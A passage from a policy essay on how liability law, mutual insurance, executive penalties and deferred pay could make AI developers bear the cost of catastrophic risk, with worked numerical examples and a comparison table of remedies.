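Friedman would divide the bill among the rivals in proportion to their risk, using a formula that might include each company's computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the bill was $200bn and the four rivals had risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $80bn, $60bn, $40bn and $20bn. A rival could lower its share by becoming less risky. But computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The formula would work better if it included the results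 of independent safety tests.

Under the scheme, any new pressure to be careful has to come from a company's rivals, since the company that causes the catastrophe could already lose everything it had. In the earlier model, if one company took no care, its rivals would together face a 2% chance of losing $500bn, an expected loss of $10bn. If all five developers acted together, they would behave like one company with $600bn. They would make sure the careless company spent about $4.4bn on care, which would reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.8%.

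Acting alone, however, none of the rivals would pay towards the careless company's precautions. Each has $125bn at stake, so the first dollar it spent would save it only 50 cents, and it would prefer the others to pay.

The scheme therefore depends on agreement among the developers. Friedman suggests they could set common safety standards, pay for outside audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. It would offer more cover to members that took more precautions, and it could inspect every developer without revealing one company's secrets to another.

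Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, which forbids companies from limiting competition at customers' expense. An agreement to share safety tools is probably lawful, but one to delay new models for six months looks more like a cartel, even if it would make a catastrophe less likely. Friedman thinks courts would uphold genuine safety agreements but suggests that Congress exempt them explicitly. The exemption should be narrow, because the same five companies could use "safety" standards to raise prices or keep new developers out.

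Companies may also take more risks if their rivals share the cost of accidents. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He worries that this might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, so he also considers making the rivals pay for losses above a fixed amount. But if that amount were $20bn, a company with $100bn would stop taking a $0.5bn precaution that reduced the chance of a $100bn accident by one percentage point. The precaution would save the company only $0.2bn on average, instead of the $1bn it would save if it bore the whole loss. Friedman also suggests making the company repay its rivals over time, which would restore much of the incentive to take precautions.

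Friedman replies that the public already bears the losses from such risk-taking. Under his scheme, they would fall on other developers, who know more about AI than the public does and would have a reason to complain.

He does not address the risk that the whole industry fails at once. A fund for insolvent insurers works because most insurers usually survive. After an AI catastrophe, customers might abandon every developer, or governments might order all of them to stop, and the rivals' promises would then be worth least when victims needed the money.

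A fund that developers paid into every year would avoid part of this problem, as long as it invested the money outside AI. Five developers each paying $2bn a year would contribute $100bn in ten years. The fund would grow too slowly to cover a catastrophe next year, but the yearly payments could depend on each company's safety record. The law would also have to cover parent companies, or a large technology company could put its AI business in a subsidiary with little money. Foreign developers with no assets in the United States could refuse to pay.

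### Executives' own money and freedom

Penalizing the people who make the decisions would put their own money at risk. That might change how they behave, even if they could pay for only a tiny part of the harm. Evidence from New England banks gives this idea some support, because managers with more of their own wealth at stake took fewer risks.

American law can already hold executives liable for torts they personally commit, and it also lets shareholders sue directors who ignored a serious danger. Any money from such a suit normally goes to the company, not to the victims. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5m, and their insurers paid.

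Criminal law can be stricter. Under federal food law, executives can be guilty of a minor crime if they had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if they did not intend it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Executives who knowingly endanger people can face much heavier penalties. In 2015, a court sentenced Stewart Parnell, who had run the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison for selling food he knew was contaminated. The food had caused a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths.

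In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for companies whose AI systems are highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could go to prison in the worst cases. Companies with weaker, narrower or less autonomous systems would face the ordinary liability rules.

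Even very rich executives could pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe did $1,000bn of harm and made Anthropic's shares worthless, its seven founders would still have about $2bn between them from selling shares when the company went public, enough to cover 0.2% of the harm. This estimate ignores tax and their other savings.

Personal liability could still do a lot to deter a founder, even if he would already lose most of his wealth in shares. If he lost shares worth $21bn but kept the $280m from his sale, his wealth would halve about six times. If victims could then take everything except $1m, it would halve another eight times. In Jones's model with γ equal to 1, each halving hurts equally, so losing the last $279m would hurt him more than losing the first $21bn.

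Companies can weaken this effect by promising to pay an executive's damages and legal costs. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, allows such indemnities if the executive acted in good faith. An indemnity is worth little once the company is bankrupt, but directors' insurance is partly meant for that situation. These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and many exclude claims for bodily injury, so they protect executives better against lawsuits from shareholders than against lawsuits from victims.

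A legislature could make executives personally pay part of what they owe by forbidding companies and insurers to cover it. Shavell points out that banning insurance may make risk-averse people more careful, and that the law already bans it for criminal fines and some civil penalties. But cautious people might then refuse the job and leave it to someone overconfident. Limiting personal liability to gross negligence and deliberate misconduct, as Aguirre does, would reduce that danger because a reasonably careful executive would have little to fear. However, executives would then owe nothing for ordinary carelessness.

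Changing how companies pay executives would be easier than suing them. Suppose a research manager earns $20m a year, and the company holds back half of it for five years. After the first five years, she would always have about $50m to lose in a catastrophe. If waiting six months cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the delay would be worth about $2m to her. The company should hold back cash rather than shares, which a catastrophe would make worthless anyway, and put it in a trust that would pay victims if a catastrophe happened.

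The same arrangement would have almost no effect on a founder. An Anthropic founder gains about $210m when the share price rises by 1%, far more than the expected saving of $2m. Deferred pay is better suited to the managers who run safety tests and approve releases.

A company can also take back bonuses it has already paid. Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover certain bonuses from executives if they correct serious mistakes in their accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault, and they may not compensate the executive for the loss. This rule covers only accounting, but Congress could write a similar one for AI safety. British regulators have gone further with large banks, which since 2015 have had to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years in cases such as serious misconduct or a major failure of risk management.

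If executives lost pay after every dangerous incident, they would have a reason to hide incidents. The penalty for hiding one should therefore be much larger than the penalty for the incident itself, and outside auditors should decide when either applies.

### How large a harm each remedy can reach

Pro rata or double liability for shareholders could supplement any of these remedies. None of them could be enforced after human extinction, but those that charge a company beforehand might make it less likely. Only Weil's and Hanson's are designed to include that risk in the charge.

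| Remedy | Largest loss it can make people pay for | What it charges before a catastrophe | What it collects after extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred or recoverable pay | Tens of millions of dollars for each manager | Pay lost after smaller accidents | Nothing |
| Executives' personal liability | What executives own outside the company, perhaps $2bn for Anthropic's seven founders | Damages or prison after smaller accidents | Nothing |
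| Compulsory insurance | About $20bn today | Premiums | Nothing |
| Minimum capital | The required amount, perhaps $100bn or more | The cost of raising money and leaving it untouched | Nothing |
| Shared residual liability | The developers' combined assets, including about $530bn in cash without OpenAI | The cost of monitoring rivals, or yearly payments into a fund | Nothing |
| Hanson's formula | Any size indirectly, but each award stops at the company's assets and insurance | Extra damages after a near miss | Nothing |
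| Weil's punitive damages | Any size indirectly, including extinction, if a near miss comes first and the company can pay the award | Punitive damages after a near miss | Nothing |
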